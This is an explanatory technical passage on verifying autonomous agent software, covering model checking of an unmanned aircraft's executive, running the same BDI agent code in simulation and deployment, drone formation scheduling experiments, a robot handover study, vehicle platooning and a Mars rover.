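In the first checked model, VEC123 changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. The simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds, during which the intruder kept approaching. When the team added this turn rate to the checked model, the difference between the model's results and the simulation's fell by about two-thirds. They ran AJPF again over the same sensor ranges, and the 500-foot property still held. They suspected that part of the remaining difference came from the time an aircraft needs to roll into a turn, which they did not model because of project constraints.

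The remaining error is on the unsafe side, because the revised model keeps the aircraft 109 feet farther apart than the simulator does. If it had kept them closer together instead, a proof of safe separation would also have held for the simulated encounter. With a 900-foot limit, AJPF would have accepted the encounter in the revised model while the simulated aircraft broke the rule. The first model would have met the 1,000-foot separation that Cameron and colleagues intended, which the simulated aircraft missed by 180 feet.

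For the 500-foot rule, the simulated aircraft had 320 feet to spare, so the error does not change the result at a sensor range of 20,000 feet. Nobody published a simulator figure for shorter ranges. If the first model also overestimated the separation by 309 feet at the shortest range, the real separation would be 635 feet, still above the limit. On the same assumption, the rule would fail at a range of about 14,300 feet, not 8,900. One precaution would be to add the known error to the limit and check for a separation of 609 feet in the revised model.

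The improved agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team took the turn rate from the same simulated manoeuvre that it used for the comparison. A better test would be to predict the separation for a different intruder speed or sensor range and then run that case in the simulator. Even then, the simulator is a model, so its 820-foot separation may differ from what a real aircraft would achieve.

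### The fuel belief

The simulator helped the team correct the environment model, and AJPF exposed an error that had not appeared in the simulated flights. After flying VEC123 through an avoidance scenario, the team checked the Executive against its list of properties. Most held but some failed, and *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* describes one failure in detail.

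During a mission, the Executive receives its fuel level when it plans to taxi out, when it plans its approach and when it plans to taxi in. It stores each level as a belief and should delete the belief before the next report arrives. Otherwise it will believe in two fuel levels at once, at most one of them correct. The debugging property requires the deletion:

```
□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))
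```

L is the amount of fuel and N is the message number. The formula means that if the Executive ever holds a particular fuel belief, it eventually stops holding it.

AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, but its short error message did not identify the faulty plan. The team ran the check again with more detailed output, which listed the Executive's beliefs at each stage. In the failing state, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh and was waiting at the ramp, and the Executive still believed it had 200 litres of fuel. This suggested a fault in the plans for approach and landing, but those plans deleted their fuel belief correctly. The team then searched the rest of the program and found three places where the Executive received a fuel level but only two where it deleted one. The deletion was missing from the start of the mission, when the aircraft was preparing to taxi.

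Adding one deed to one plan fixed the error. AJPF then rechecked the property and found no violation in 365 states. This took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, much longer than the failed check, which had stopped at the first counterexample.

The error could have led the Executive to use the wrong fuel level and approve a route for which the aircraft did not have enough fuel. The simulated flights did not reveal this because VEC123 always had plenty of fuel, so the Executive would have made the same decision with either level. The team suggests that a simulation might have exposed the error if the aircraft had been minutes from Sumburgh without enough fuel to land. A set of simulations that varied the initial fuel might have produced such a case, but only if someone had thought to vary it.

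Model checking also depended on someone thinking of the right property to check. The three properties about knowing the fuel level before each stage could not have exposed the error, because an Executive with two fuel beliefs still has a fuel belief. No Rule of the Air mentions deleting old data, either. The team found the error because it had written a property about how the program should manage its beliefs.

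### Why more realism can cover fewer cases

The team explains that a more realistic environment model does not always give better evidence, using the example of a sensor that reports only whether an intruder is approaching head-on. AJPF can try both answers every time the Executive polls the sensor. Ten polls then have 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories, which cover everything the sensor could report.

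If the team replaces this sensor with a model of moving aircraft, the agent receives only the readings that the aircraft's positions produce. In the encounter with a fixed sensor range, only one sequence of events is then possible. If no modelled aircraft approaches head-on, AJPF never runs the plans for that situation and so cannot find errors in them. The realistic model adds detail about distances but may leave some of the agent's decisions unchecked.

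The simple model, however, cannot express the 500-foot rule. The team therefore recommends checking an agent in several environment models, some with only yes-or-no reports and some with distances. Engineers can also vary more of the realistic model, such as the intruder's starting point, speed and heading. But every addition multiplies the number of cases, and AJPF needed about 20 seconds for each new state in the successful fuel check.

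Using several models leaves the problem of combining their results. AJPF showed that the full Executive eventually starts to avoid an intruder, and that a reduced Executive keeps 500 feet away from one. Neither result shows that the full Executive reacts soon enough to keep that distance. The team could check this by running the full Executive in the model with distances, or by proving a limit on its reaction time and including that delay in the reduced version.

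### Perfect sensors and one intruder

The 23 properties assume that the sensors are always accurate. Webster, Fisher and colleagues had already dropped this assumption in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, using a separate model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. They gave the aircraft a sensor that correctly identified a head-on approach 95 per cent of the time, and the aircraft turned right as required on only 87 per cent of the paths through the model.

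The lower figure probably arises because the property requires a correct response throughout a run, which can include several approaches. If each approach has a 95 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting all of them is 90 per cent for two approaches and 86 per cent for three. In a similar model, Cameron and colleagues gave the sensor an error rate of 0.01 per cent and found that the aircraft obeyed the rule 99.98 per cent of the time. Both results show that a correct rule for responding to intruders is not enough if the sensor sometimes misses them, but they come from simplified models written for PRISM and do not measure the reliability of the Gwendolen Executive.

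The 500-foot study used a placeholder sensor that reacted to any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course with VEC123. This was good enough for one intruder that flew straight towards VEC123 and never changed course, but in busy airspace it could trigger unnecessary manoeuvres. A second intruder could also be in the way when VEC123 turned right. The Executive responds the same way whatever direction an intruder comes from, so new encounters would mainly test whether the Planner and the flight control system can find and fly a safe route.

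The study also leaves out the remote pilot. The team assumes that a person on the ground sets the aircraft's goals and can take control at any time, but none of the 23 properties describes how the Executive should hand over control or take it back. If the radio link fails, the Executive must fly alone, at least for a while, so the team expects regulators to examine it as closely as other onboard systems.

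All the flights were simulated, and the team presents the study as a proof of concept. AJPF had not gone through tool qualification, which the team considers necessary before a regulator could accept its results.

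## Running the same agent code in simulation and deployment

VEC123's complete Executive flew the simulated mission, but the 500-foot check used a cut-down version. Simulations often have a similar weakness. An agent written for a robot seldom runs in a simulator without changes, so engineers write a second version for the simulator. If that version passes a test, it may have passed because of the rewrite.

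The indoor robot shows how this can happen. Its original program has no plan for losing the path on the way to the charger, so the motor controller keeps obeying the last command and the robot drives on. Suppose an engineer wants to try the robot in a general-purpose simulator and rewrites its three plans like this:

```
At every time step
    if there is an obstacle                 stay here
    else if recharging and there is a path  move 10 cm along the path
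    else                                    stay here
```

The simulated robot moves only at steps where a rule makes it move, so it stands still when the path disappears. The engineer has accidentally fixed the fault in the simulator, so every simulated test of a lost path passes even though the deployed robot still has the fault.

Even an accurate rewrite of the agent for the simulator goes out of date if a programmer changes the robot's plans and forgets to update the simulator, and later tests then run a program that nobody will deploy. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should run the same agent program in both simulation and deployment. They reason that any problem that appears only after deployment must then be due to the simulated environment, since nobody has translated the agent.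 Their own experiment shows that this claim is slightly too strong, because a difference in scheduling can also cause such problems.

### Three ways to simulate a BDI agent

One way to avoid rewriting the agent's code is to add a simulator to the agent platform. Jason, a widely used BDI platform, has a mode in which every simulation step runs one reasoning cycle of each agent. Baiardi and colleagues doubt that a simulator built this way can match established ones in speed, graphics or modelling of the surroundings. The environments built into agent platforms also typically change only when an agent acts, so a box would never fall in front of the indoor robot by itself.

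Developers can instead rebuild BDI agents inside an existing simulator, as others have done for NetLogo and GAMA. These simulators were designed to study how large numbers of simple agents behave together, and their own agents have no beliefs or plans. To test a deployable agent, developers must rewrite it for the simulator, which brings back the problem of having two versions of the agent.

The remaining option is to keep both tools and synchronise them. The simulator sends perceptions to the agent platform and receives actions back. This preserves the agent's code, but someone has to decide how much simulated time passes while an agent reasons. The simplest rule is one reasoning cycle per time step. Davoust, Gavigan and colleagues object in *An Architecture for Integrating BDI Agents with a Simulation Environment* that this ties the agent's speed to the simulator's precision. An engineer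 who shortens the step from 100 milliseconds to 10 to model flight more accurately also makes the agent reason ten times as often. And if the agent needs a minute to choose a plan, the simulation pauses until it finishes, whereas the real world would keep changing.

Davoust and colleagues therefore run the simulator and each agent in separate threads, which are parts of a program that can run at the same time. The simulator overwrites each agent's latest perceptions instead of sending them as messages, so a slow agent misses some changes but never works through a backlog of old ones. If an agent finishes before the simulated clock advances, it waits. Otherwise it might see its surroundings unchanged and conclude that its last action had failed.

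They tested this design with simulated drones that followed birds around Ottawa airport. Up to about 65 frames per second, the agents completed one reasoning cycle per frame. At about 75, their cycles took longer than a frame and the simulation continued without waiting for them, as intended. This limit depends on the computer that runs the test, and a drone's own processor might fall behind at a much lower frame rate. The team left the task of matching reasoning speed to real hardware for later work.

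Baiardi and colleagues avoid synchronisation by having the simulator run the agent interpreter directly. An earlier project similarly put Jason's interpreter inside the simulator MASON, but to study societies rather than to test software for deployment. It also ran a complete reasoning cycle at every step, which Baiardi and colleagues consider too coarse for testing.

### What belongs behind the interface

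An unchanged agent can run in a simulator only if its program never deals with the machine directly. It must instead call an interface, a fixed set of functions that has one implementation for the robot and another for the simulator. Baiardi and colleagues identify five things that the interface must cover:

| The agent uses | On a robot | In a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The system clock | The simulated clock |
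| Random numbers | An ordinary generator | A generator that the simulator controls |
| Perceptions | Sensors and the code that interprets them | Facts computed from the simulated surroundings |
| Actions | Motors and other hardware | Changes to the simulated surroundings |
| Messages | A network | Simulated delivery, with limited range, delays and losses |

Timing errors are easy to introduce when an agent's program uses the system clock. Suppose the indoor robot gives up on a blocked corridor after 30 seconds. In a simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time, it would wait 3,000 simulated seconds, or 50 minutes. Failures can also be harder to investigate if the agent uses its own random number generator, because a rerun with the simulator's original seed may take a different course and not reproduce the failure.

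Simulated actions need a realistic duration. In Baiardi and colleagues' drone experiment, an agent that decides to move records a destination, and the simulator then moves the drone towards it at no more than one metre per second. Messages need realistic delays too, because a simulator that delivers every message instantly cannot show what happens when one arrives late.

The interface also determines which code the simulation tests. The indoor robot's perception code turns a distance of 1.4 metres into the belief that there is an obstacle. If this code sits behind the interface, the simulator may supply the belief without running the code. This is often easier, but a wrong threshold would go unnoticed. If the interface passes the distance instead, the same perception code runs in simulation and deployment, but the simulator needs a realistic model of the scanner.

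A simulator may also lack a function that the agent needs. Baiardi and colleagues warn that this can go unnoticed through many successful runs, until an unusual event makes the agent call the missing function. They suggest checking in advance that every action in the agent's program has an implementation.

With the interface in place, engineers can try out an agent before its robot is available. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes letting an inspector ask why a nuclear inspection robot cannot go to a certain waypoint. The agent would attempt the instruction as a dry run and report which rule prevents it, for example that the waypoint is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. According to the paper, this would probably require modifying the agent's reasoning cycle. The deployed robot would then have to run the modified agent, because otherwise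 the inspector would be questioning a different program.

### The same source on another platform

The behaviour of a group of agents depends on how their operations are scheduled as well as on their source code. Suppose one agent carries out operations a, b and c in that order, and another carries out x, y and z. If each agent has its own thread, the operating system can interleave the six operations in 20 different orders. If both agents run on an event loop, a single thread that takes tasks from a queue, only two orders are possible: axbycz and xaybzc. A test on the event loop cannot reveal a fault that occurs only in the other 18 orders.

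In *On the External Concurrency of Current BDI Frameworks for MAS*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2024) examined how seven BDI platforms run their agents. They wrote a small program in which two agents exchange messages and record which thread they are using. It worked on four of the platforms, and for the other three the team relied on documentation and source code. The developers of five platforms confirmed the findings, and the other two did not reply.

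| Platform | How agents run by default | Can a developer change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | On a shared pool of threads | Yes |
| Jadex | On a shared pool of threads | Yes |
| JaKtA | All on one thread | Yes |
| Jason | One thread per agent | Yes |
| GOAL | One thread per agent | Only to make the agents take turns |
| Phidias | One thread per agent | No |
| SPADE-BDI | All on one event loop | No |

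JaKtA uses one thread by default because this makes runs repeatable, which helps with debugging and simulation. A developer can switch to one thread per agent by changing a single setting. The agents' plans stay the same, but the system can then behave in ways that earlier tests on one thread could not have shown. Baiardi and colleagues recommend that platforms make the choice of threading visible, since most hide it.

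The interpreter can differ too. GOAL's own platform runs agents with the help of a Prolog system, while AJPF has its own interpreter for GOAL agents. AJPF's manual has a chapter on the differences between the two versions of the language. A proof about a GOAL agent running in AJPF's interpreter is therefore weaker evidence about how the same source code behaves on GOAL's own platform.

Finally, the processor affects how old the agent's information is when it acts. Suppose deliberation takes five milliseconds on a developer's computer and half a second on a drone's processor. A drone flying at ten metres per second then travels five centimetres during deliberation in simulation, but five metres in deployment. The agent chooses the same plan both times, but on the slower processor the plan may no longer suit the situation.

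### Sharing code with the model checker

Like a simulator's results, a model checker's results apply to the robot only if the checked program behaves like the deployed one. AJPF, which is part of the MCAPL software package, deals with this by checking the program that will run. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) describes one command for running a multi-agent system and another for checking it. Both use the same agent source files and interpreter, and only the environment, a separate Java class, needs to change.

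The match is close but incomplete, because in operation an ordinary Java virtual machine, rather than Java PathFinder, executes the interpreter. The 2024 release also requires Java 8, because its bundled version of Java PathFinder does not work with later versions of Java. A team that moved its agent to a newer version of Java would no longer be running it on the Java version used for verification.

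In vGOAL, the interpreter instead shares code with the tool that generates states for the model checker NuSMV. Both use this code to calculate what each robot may do next and how the result changes its beliefs and goals.

Yang and Holvoet also proved in 2024 that the generated states match the formal definition of vGOAL, using a relation called bisimulation. Two systems are bisimilar if they start in matching states and every step that either can take from a matching state has a counterpart in the other that again leads to matching states. Any property that NuSMV can check therefore holds either in both systems or in neither. But the proof carries over to the robots only if the interpreter follows the formal definition.

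In 2025, Yang and Holvoet reported in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* that the interpreter and the state generator shared the code for updating each robot but used it differently. The interpreter made new decisions as soon as one robot had finished its action, while the state generator waited until all of them had finished.

In their example, two robots must each pass through an intermediate location on the way to the same destination. The first robot to request access to the destination gets it, and Robot 1 has priority if both request it at once. In operation, Robot 2 goes first if it reaches its intermediate location sooner. In the generated model, both robots always finish their first move together, so they request access at the same time and Robot 1 goes first. A model checker would therefore confirm that Robot 1 always goes first when both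 moves succeed, which is false for the real robots.

Yang and Holvoet could have corrected either the state generator or the interpreter. Allowing robots to finish at different times in the state generator would have made the number of states grow exponentially, so they changed the interpreter to wait until every robot has finished. Their May 2025 conference summary of vGOAL describes the model as reflecting the program's exact execution, but this is true only of robots that use the revised interpreter.

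The correction makes the robots slower to respond. If one robot needs a minute to cross the warehouse, another that has picked up its workpiece in five seconds must wait 55 seconds for its next instruction. To shorten the wait, Yang and Holvoet divide long actions into short ones, for example by splitting a journey from A to D into journeys from A to B, B to C and C to D. They expected this to increase the number of states only linearly but had not yet tested it. Their published procedure sets no time limit on the wait, so a robot that stopped reporting could hold up all the others.

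In effect, Yang and Holvoet make the real robots behave as regularly as the model. This is possible in a warehouse where one program sends instructions to every robot. Drones that each carry their own agent have no such coordinator, so a simulation has to reproduce their irregular behaviour.

### How finely to divide a reasoning cycle

Baiardi and colleagues built such a simulation by connecting JaKtA to Alchemist, a discrete-event simulator. A simulator of this kind keeps a list of future events and jumps from each one to the next, instead of advancing in fixed steps. The developer must decide how much of an agent's reasoning counts as one event, because nothing else can happen in the middle of an event. The team compared three choices:

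| Scheduling | What runs without interruption | What the simulation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | One reasoning cycle of every agent | Agents that run at different speeds |
| Whole cycles | One reasoning cycle of one agent | Changes between an agent's sensing and its action |
| Separate phases | One agent's sensing, deliberation or action | Changes during a single phase |

Suppose the indoor robot senses a clear corridor, a box falls 0.3 seconds later, and the robot acts after 0.8 seconds. If the simulation runs sensing and acting as separate phases, the robot sets off towards the box and stops only in its next cycle. If the simulation runs each cycle as a whole, the robot senses and acts at the same instant, so the box falls either before both or after both, and the dangerous case can never occur in simulation.

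With several agents, separate phases also allow many more orders of events. If 17 agents each complete one cycle, there are about 3.6 × 10^14 possible orders when each cycle runs as a whole and about 9 × 10^52 when its phases run separately.

AJPF also works with whole cycles, so a proof about a group of agents may miss faults that depend on how the agents' phases interleave. Proofs about one agent's beliefs are less affected. For example, a car that accelerates only when it believes this is safe will still follow that rule when the belief is out of date, but accelerating may no longer be safe.

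An even finer simulation could treat every change to a belief or goal as a separate event. Baiardi and colleagues left this out because an outside observer of the agents could not distinguish it from a simulation with separate phases. The extra detail would mainly help people debugging the interpreter itself.

### One leader and sixteen followers

Baiardi and colleagues tested the three kinds of scheduling on a formation of 17 simulated drones. The leader flew around a circle of five-metre radius every ten minutes. The 16 followers had to stay 2.5 metres from the leader and space themselves evenly around it. They started at random positions up to ten metres from the centre, had access to their exact coordinates and could fly at one metre per second. Messages reached any drone within five metres, and a follower that received no messages from the leader hovered in place.

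The agents' programs were very short. The leader's only plan was to fly to the next point on the circle, invite nearby drones to join the formation, and repeat. A follower that received an invitation worked out its place in the formation and flew there. The team deliberately wrote programs that work only if the agents stay synchronized, to see which simulations would reveal this weakness.

The team measured error as the sum of the followers' squared distances from their ideal positions. If every follower were one metre out of place, the error would be 16 square metres; if every follower were five metres out, it would be 400. Each simulation covered 25 minutes of flight, and they ran every setting 100 times with different random seeds. The seeds changed the followers' starting positions and, except in lockstep, the timing of their reasoning.

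In lockstep, every agent completed one cycle per second. In the other simulations the team varied the frequency, and also the drift, which measures how irregular the cycles are. With a drift of 0.5, the standard deviation of an agent's frequency is half its average, so some cycles start much earlier or later than others. The table shows whether the drones kept their formation:

| Scheduling | 1 Hz, no drift | 2 Hz, no drift | 1 Hz, drift 0.5 | 2 Hz, drift 0.5 |
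|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Whole cycles | Yes | Yes | No | Fairly well |
| Separate phases | No | Yes | No | Fairly well |

Without drift, one cycle per second appeared to be enough in the two coarser simulations. Every agent ran equally often, and each follower acted at the moment it sensed, so the followers kept up with the leader even though nothing in their programs ensured this.

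When the team simulated separate phases, deliberation and action each came after a random delay. At 1 Hz each delay averaged one second, so a follower acted on information that was two seconds old on average. In about 9 per cent of cycles it was more than four seconds old, and the formation broke up. At 2 Hz the average age fell to one second and the drones kept their places. A developer who had used only a coarse simulation would have approved drones running at 1 Hz that might have failed in flight.

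Old information alone does not explain the size of the errors, because the leader moves at only about five centimetres per second and so covers about ten centimetres in two seconds. Baiardi and colleagues attribute the failure to lost synchronisation but do not trace the cause further. Slow followers may build up a queue of old invitations, since an agent handles one event per cycle. Alternatively, a follower may drop more than five metres behind, receive no messages and hover while the leader flies on.

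The two versions of the simulation may also differ in agent speed. With whole cycles, deliberation and action take no time. With separate phases, their delays seem to be added to the normal interval between cycles, so an agent set to 1 Hz would complete only about one cycle every three seconds. Some of the failure may therefore come from slower agents rather than interleaving. A run with whole cycles at a third of a hertz would help separate the two causes, but the team tested only 1, 2 and 4 Hz.

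At a drift of 0.5, even the simulation that ran whole cycles, without separate phases, showed that 1 Hz was too slow. At a drift of 0.7, the two kinds of simulation gave different results even at 2 Hz, though the difference shrank at higher frequencies. Baiardi and colleagues found that simulating whole cycles tends to give overly optimistic results when the frequency is barely sufficient. Developers who specify a minimum speed for a drone's computer therefore also need to specify how irregular its cycles may be. Alternatively, they could rewrite the agents to no longer depend on staying synchronized.

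### The same program as ordinary threads

To show that the program could run outside the simulator, the team ran the 17 agents on a desktop computer, each in its own thread. They did not change the agents' plans, but they had to reimplement the functions behind the interface, including the one that moves the leader to its next point.

The formation failed again, with an error that neither settled nor fell towards zero. Baiardi and colleagues found the result comparable to the simulation with separate phases. The program had looked sound in lockstep but did not work when its agents ran concurrently, which supports their main point.

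The agreement is less precise than it sounds, because the threads ran as fast as the computer allowed and the paper reports neither their frequency nor their drift. A modern processor could probably run such short programs far more than twice a second, and at that speed the simulation with separate phases predicts success unless the drift is large. The failure on the desktop may therefore have had a different cause from the failure at 1 Hz. Measuring the threads' timing and simulating those values would have been a stronger test. The paper also plots only one desktop run, compared with 100 for each simulated setting.

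Baiardi and colleagues flew no real drones. They count software as deployed when it runs on its final platform rather than in a simulator, even if it controls nothing physical. A desktop program can therefore be a deployment, but the desktop was not the final platform for these agents. Software still calculated each drone's position and which messages it received. As in the simulator, positions were exact and every message arrived if the drones were close enough. Neither run included satellite positioning errors, lost messages or wind, so these could not make the results differ.

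Nobody has shown that JaKtA can run at 2 Hz on a drone's onboard computer, or that the random delays in the simulation resemble those of a real drone. Nobody has connected these agents to a drone's sensors, motors and radio either, which would require a third implementation of the interface. The team has a preliminary demonstration with ground robots, but expects difficulties with low-power processors, networks and real-time limits.

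Other platforms may also be harder to connect to a simulator. Members of the team had developed JaKtA and Alchemist, which both run on the Java virtual machine, and JaKtA already let developers replace its scheduler. Phidias does not allow this, and its developers told the team that supporting other kinds of scheduling would require a complete redesign.

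## Studies on robots and road vehicles

VEC123 and the simulated drones existed only in software, so their developers could only compare one model with another. A robot that hands objects to people is easier to test physically. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) estimates how often such a robot succeeds by using model checking, simulation and experiments with volunteers, and uses each result to correct the others. Other teams have combined methods for vehicle platoons, a simulated Mars rover and a self-driving van, all controlled by BDI agents.

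### Three ways to measure one success rate

The robot was BERT2. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had tested its table-leg handovers in simulation, partly with tests generated by BDI agents. A motion-tracking system follows the person's head and hand, and sensors in the robot's fingers register the pull on the leg. If gaze, pressure and hand location do not all appear correct within a time limit, BERT2 keeps hold of the leg.

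The team required at least 95 per cent of handovers to succeed in a factory and at least 60 per cent in a research laboratory. They compared success rates first because a percentage can show disagreements that a yes-or-no result does not.

The model checker PRISM analysed about 300 lines of handwritten code describing the person, the robot, its sensors and a clock. The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated person. The same code controlled the physical robot, which attempted ten handovers with each of ten volunteers. The volunteers first practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. All three methods covered only this "typical use case", in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to work.

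The team obtained these results, in this order:

| Method | Handovers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First PRISM model | Calculated | 99.9995% |
| First simulator | 100 | 80% |
| Physical robot | 100 | 88% |
| Revised simulator | 500 | 87.8% |
| Revised PRISM model | Calculated | 88.0% |

The first PRISM model was too optimistic. The team had no measurements of the sensors, so they assumed that each was right 95 per cent of the time, which meant all three would be right together 86 per cent of the time. But the modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, and it needed all three to be right only once. If each round of readings were independent, six rounds in a row would fail only about eight times in a million.

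In the first simulations, the object sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand while the robot was picking it up or carrying it. Nobody had considered this, so the PRISM model did not include it. The program that checked the simulated tests also missed these slips, because it started checking only after the sensors had given correct readings. The team rewrote the program to start checking when the robot grasps the object, and 80 of 100 simulated handovers then passed.

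Before recruiting volunteers, the researchers had the physical robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, far less often than in simulation. In the experiments with volunteers, 12 handovers failed. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the person's hand three times.

### Revising the models

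The team used these failures to correct the simulator. They replaced default values for weights, materials and joint limits with realistic ones. They made the simulated motion tracker lose the object in 3.1 per cent of readings, since the real tracker had lost it in about the same share of handovers. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from five newtons to one by trial and error, because some volunteers had pulled very gently.

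Adding the measured sensor error rates to the PRISM model barely changed the success rate, which stayed near 100 per cent. In the experiments, the pressure sensor had spoiled 7 per cent of handovers, but the model applied that rate to each reading and then let the robot try again. When the team allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0 per cent. It fell to 88.2 per cent when they added dropped objects, and to 88.0 per cent when they also added a software crash that had appeared in simulation.

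This final figure is the product of four measured rates:

```
pressure sensed correctly      91/98   =  0.929
hand located correctly         95/98   =  0.969
object not dropped             98/100  =  0.980
software did not crash        499/500  =  0.998

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.980 × 0.998  =  0.880
```

The first three rates come from the same 100 handovers that gave the experimental result of 88 per cent, so the revised model was almost bound to agree with that result. The revised simulator's agreement is also weak evidence, because the team had adjusted it to reproduce the observed failures. Webster and colleagues argue that separately built models are valuable because they are less likely to contain the same mistake, but tuning both models to one experiment makes them less independent.

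They summarise the three final results as 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1, which makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. With 88 successes in 100 handovers, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 80 and 93 per cent. This range assumes that the handovers were independent, although each volunteer took part in ten. The range is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory requirement and misses the factory one.

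The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes than for refining the percentage. It revealed the dropped objects, the simulator's poor model of grip and the incorrect use of the sensor rates in the PRISM model.

### A crash and an untested danger

The crash occurred in one of the 500 revised simulations, when the control program could not connect to its motion planner in time and had no code to handle this. If the physical robot crashes equally often, there is an 82 per cent chance that 100 handovers would pass without a crash. PRISM could not have found the fault, because the handwritten model did not contain the faulty code. The crash may have happened only because the simulation overloaded the computer, but the team could not rule out a crash on the real robot, so they added it to the model as a precaution.

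They also checked seven other requirements, without trying to resolve the disagreements. The table gives five of them, with the number of passes out of the tests that checked each requirement:

| Requirement | Physical robot | Revised simulator | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the object if the person is not ready | Not checked | 53 of 53 | Probability 1 |
| Release the object if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | Probability 0.88 |
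| Release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | Probability 0.998 |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Not checked | Not modelled |

The methods gave different results for releasing the object because they defined "ready" differently. In the simulator, a person counted as ready if the sensor readings indicated it, so the perfect score shows only that the control code acts on those readings. The experimenters judged readiness by watching the volunteers, and the PRISM formula used the modelled person's actual state, so both methods counted sensor errors as failures.

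The robot must not release the object to someone who is not ready, because this could hurt them, but none of the three methods really tested this rule. Every volunteer was ready, and so was the simulated person in every test. The 53 simulated checks of the rule match the 53 cases in which a sensor wrongly reported that the person was not ready. In the PRISM model, the person was always ready and the sensors never reported readiness by mistake, so the robot could not break the rule. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had earlier seen BERT2's code break it in two simulated tests.

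The physical robot exceeded its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 tests, a fault that also appeared in simulation. The paper's text gives 78 violations, but it also calls them occasional, which fits the 20 in its table. The experiments also revealed a gap in the simulations, because real people often came within ten centimetres of the robot and the simulated person never did.

If methods still disagree after several revisions, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only the lowest result. For example, estimates of 92, 98 and 93 per cent would support a claim of at least 92. This is safe only if the lowest estimate is not too high. The rule would have given "at least 80 per cent" for the first two BERT2 results. That was probably true, but partly by luck, because the first simulator did not reproduce the sensor failures that spoiled ten real handovers, but the object was dropped often enough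 in simulation to make up for them.

### Which code ran in the platoon study

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote Gwendolen agents that decide when a vehicle may join or leave. A vehicle joins in the middle of a platoon as follows:

1. Its agent asks the leader for permission.
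2. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back, widening the gap from about 5 metres to about 17.
3. Once the gap is open, the leader sends its agreement, and the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control and, within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, automatic steering.
5. The agent reports to the leader, which orders the gap to close.

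AJPF checked the program of one following vehicle. It proved, for example, that an agent never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement, and never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough. The checks took around 12 hours, because AJPF tried every combination of incoming beliefs and messages. Checking several vehicles together was not feasible, and AJPF cannot measure time.

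The team therefore built timed automata by hand for a leader and three followers, and checked them with UPPAAL in under three seconds. UPPAAL proved that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving 30 to 50. The team's durations for the separate steps of joining add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, and the paper does not explain the difference.

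Kamali and colleagues also proved a theorem that combines the two kinds of result. If each agent's program has the required belief properties in an untimed environment, and the timed model of the whole platoon has the required timing properties, then the platoon has both. The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The untimed environment must allow everything that can really happen. If a message really arrives within three seconds, for example, the model may say only that it arrives eventually.
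- No property may mix time with belief, as in "within five seconds the agent believes it has permission".
- The agents' reasoning must take no time. This is a reasonable approximation here, because the manoeuvres take many seconds.
- The automata must behave as the agent programs do.

The last condition is the hardest to establish for automata built by hand. The team wrote formulas that describe the automata's behaviour and used AJPF to check them on the agent code. This catches some differences, but a program could satisfy all the formulas and still do something the automata do not allow. The team planned to generate the automata from the code instead.

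The evidence about where each piece of software ran is clearer for simulation than for physical vehicles:

| Software | Where it ran |
|---|---|
| Gwendolen program of a following vehicle | AJPF and TORCS, a driving simulator |
| Timed automata | UPPAAL |
| Conventional controllers | TORCS and probably Jaguar rovers, which are small outdoor robots |

Kamali and colleagues write that they validated the vehicle part of the system on the rovers but were still moving the agent architecture to a real vehicle. The rovers therefore most likely tested the controllers and not the verified agent. They give no results from the rover trials or the TORCS simulations, and do not report any faults found by any method.

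The verified program also lacked procedures for keeping the platoon safe when messages are late and for dissolving it when the delay is too long. When these procedures were included, AJPF could not verify any property. A platoon needs both before it can use a public road, so the proof covers a simpler program than the one that would have to be deployed.

### Four tools for a Mars rover

A radio message takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that decides for itself could work much faster. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity. The agent patrols three waypoints. It should skip a waypoint if the radiation there is too high, and keep the arm and camera mast closed in strong wind.

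The team had no single tool that suited every component, so they divided the work:

| Component | Tool | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | AJPF | If the agent orders a move to A, it eventually believes the rover is at A |
| Agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny, a program verifier | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every command eventually receives a result |
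| Messages in the running simulation | ROSMonitoring, a runtime verification tool | Wind and radiation readings are never negative |

Only AJPF examined the agent program itself. For Dafny, the team wrote a separate model of how the agent responds to wind and radiation. They considered the message-handling code, written in C++ or Python, impractical to verify directly, so they wrote models of it for FDR4. The monitors checked assumptions of the Dafny model during the simulation.

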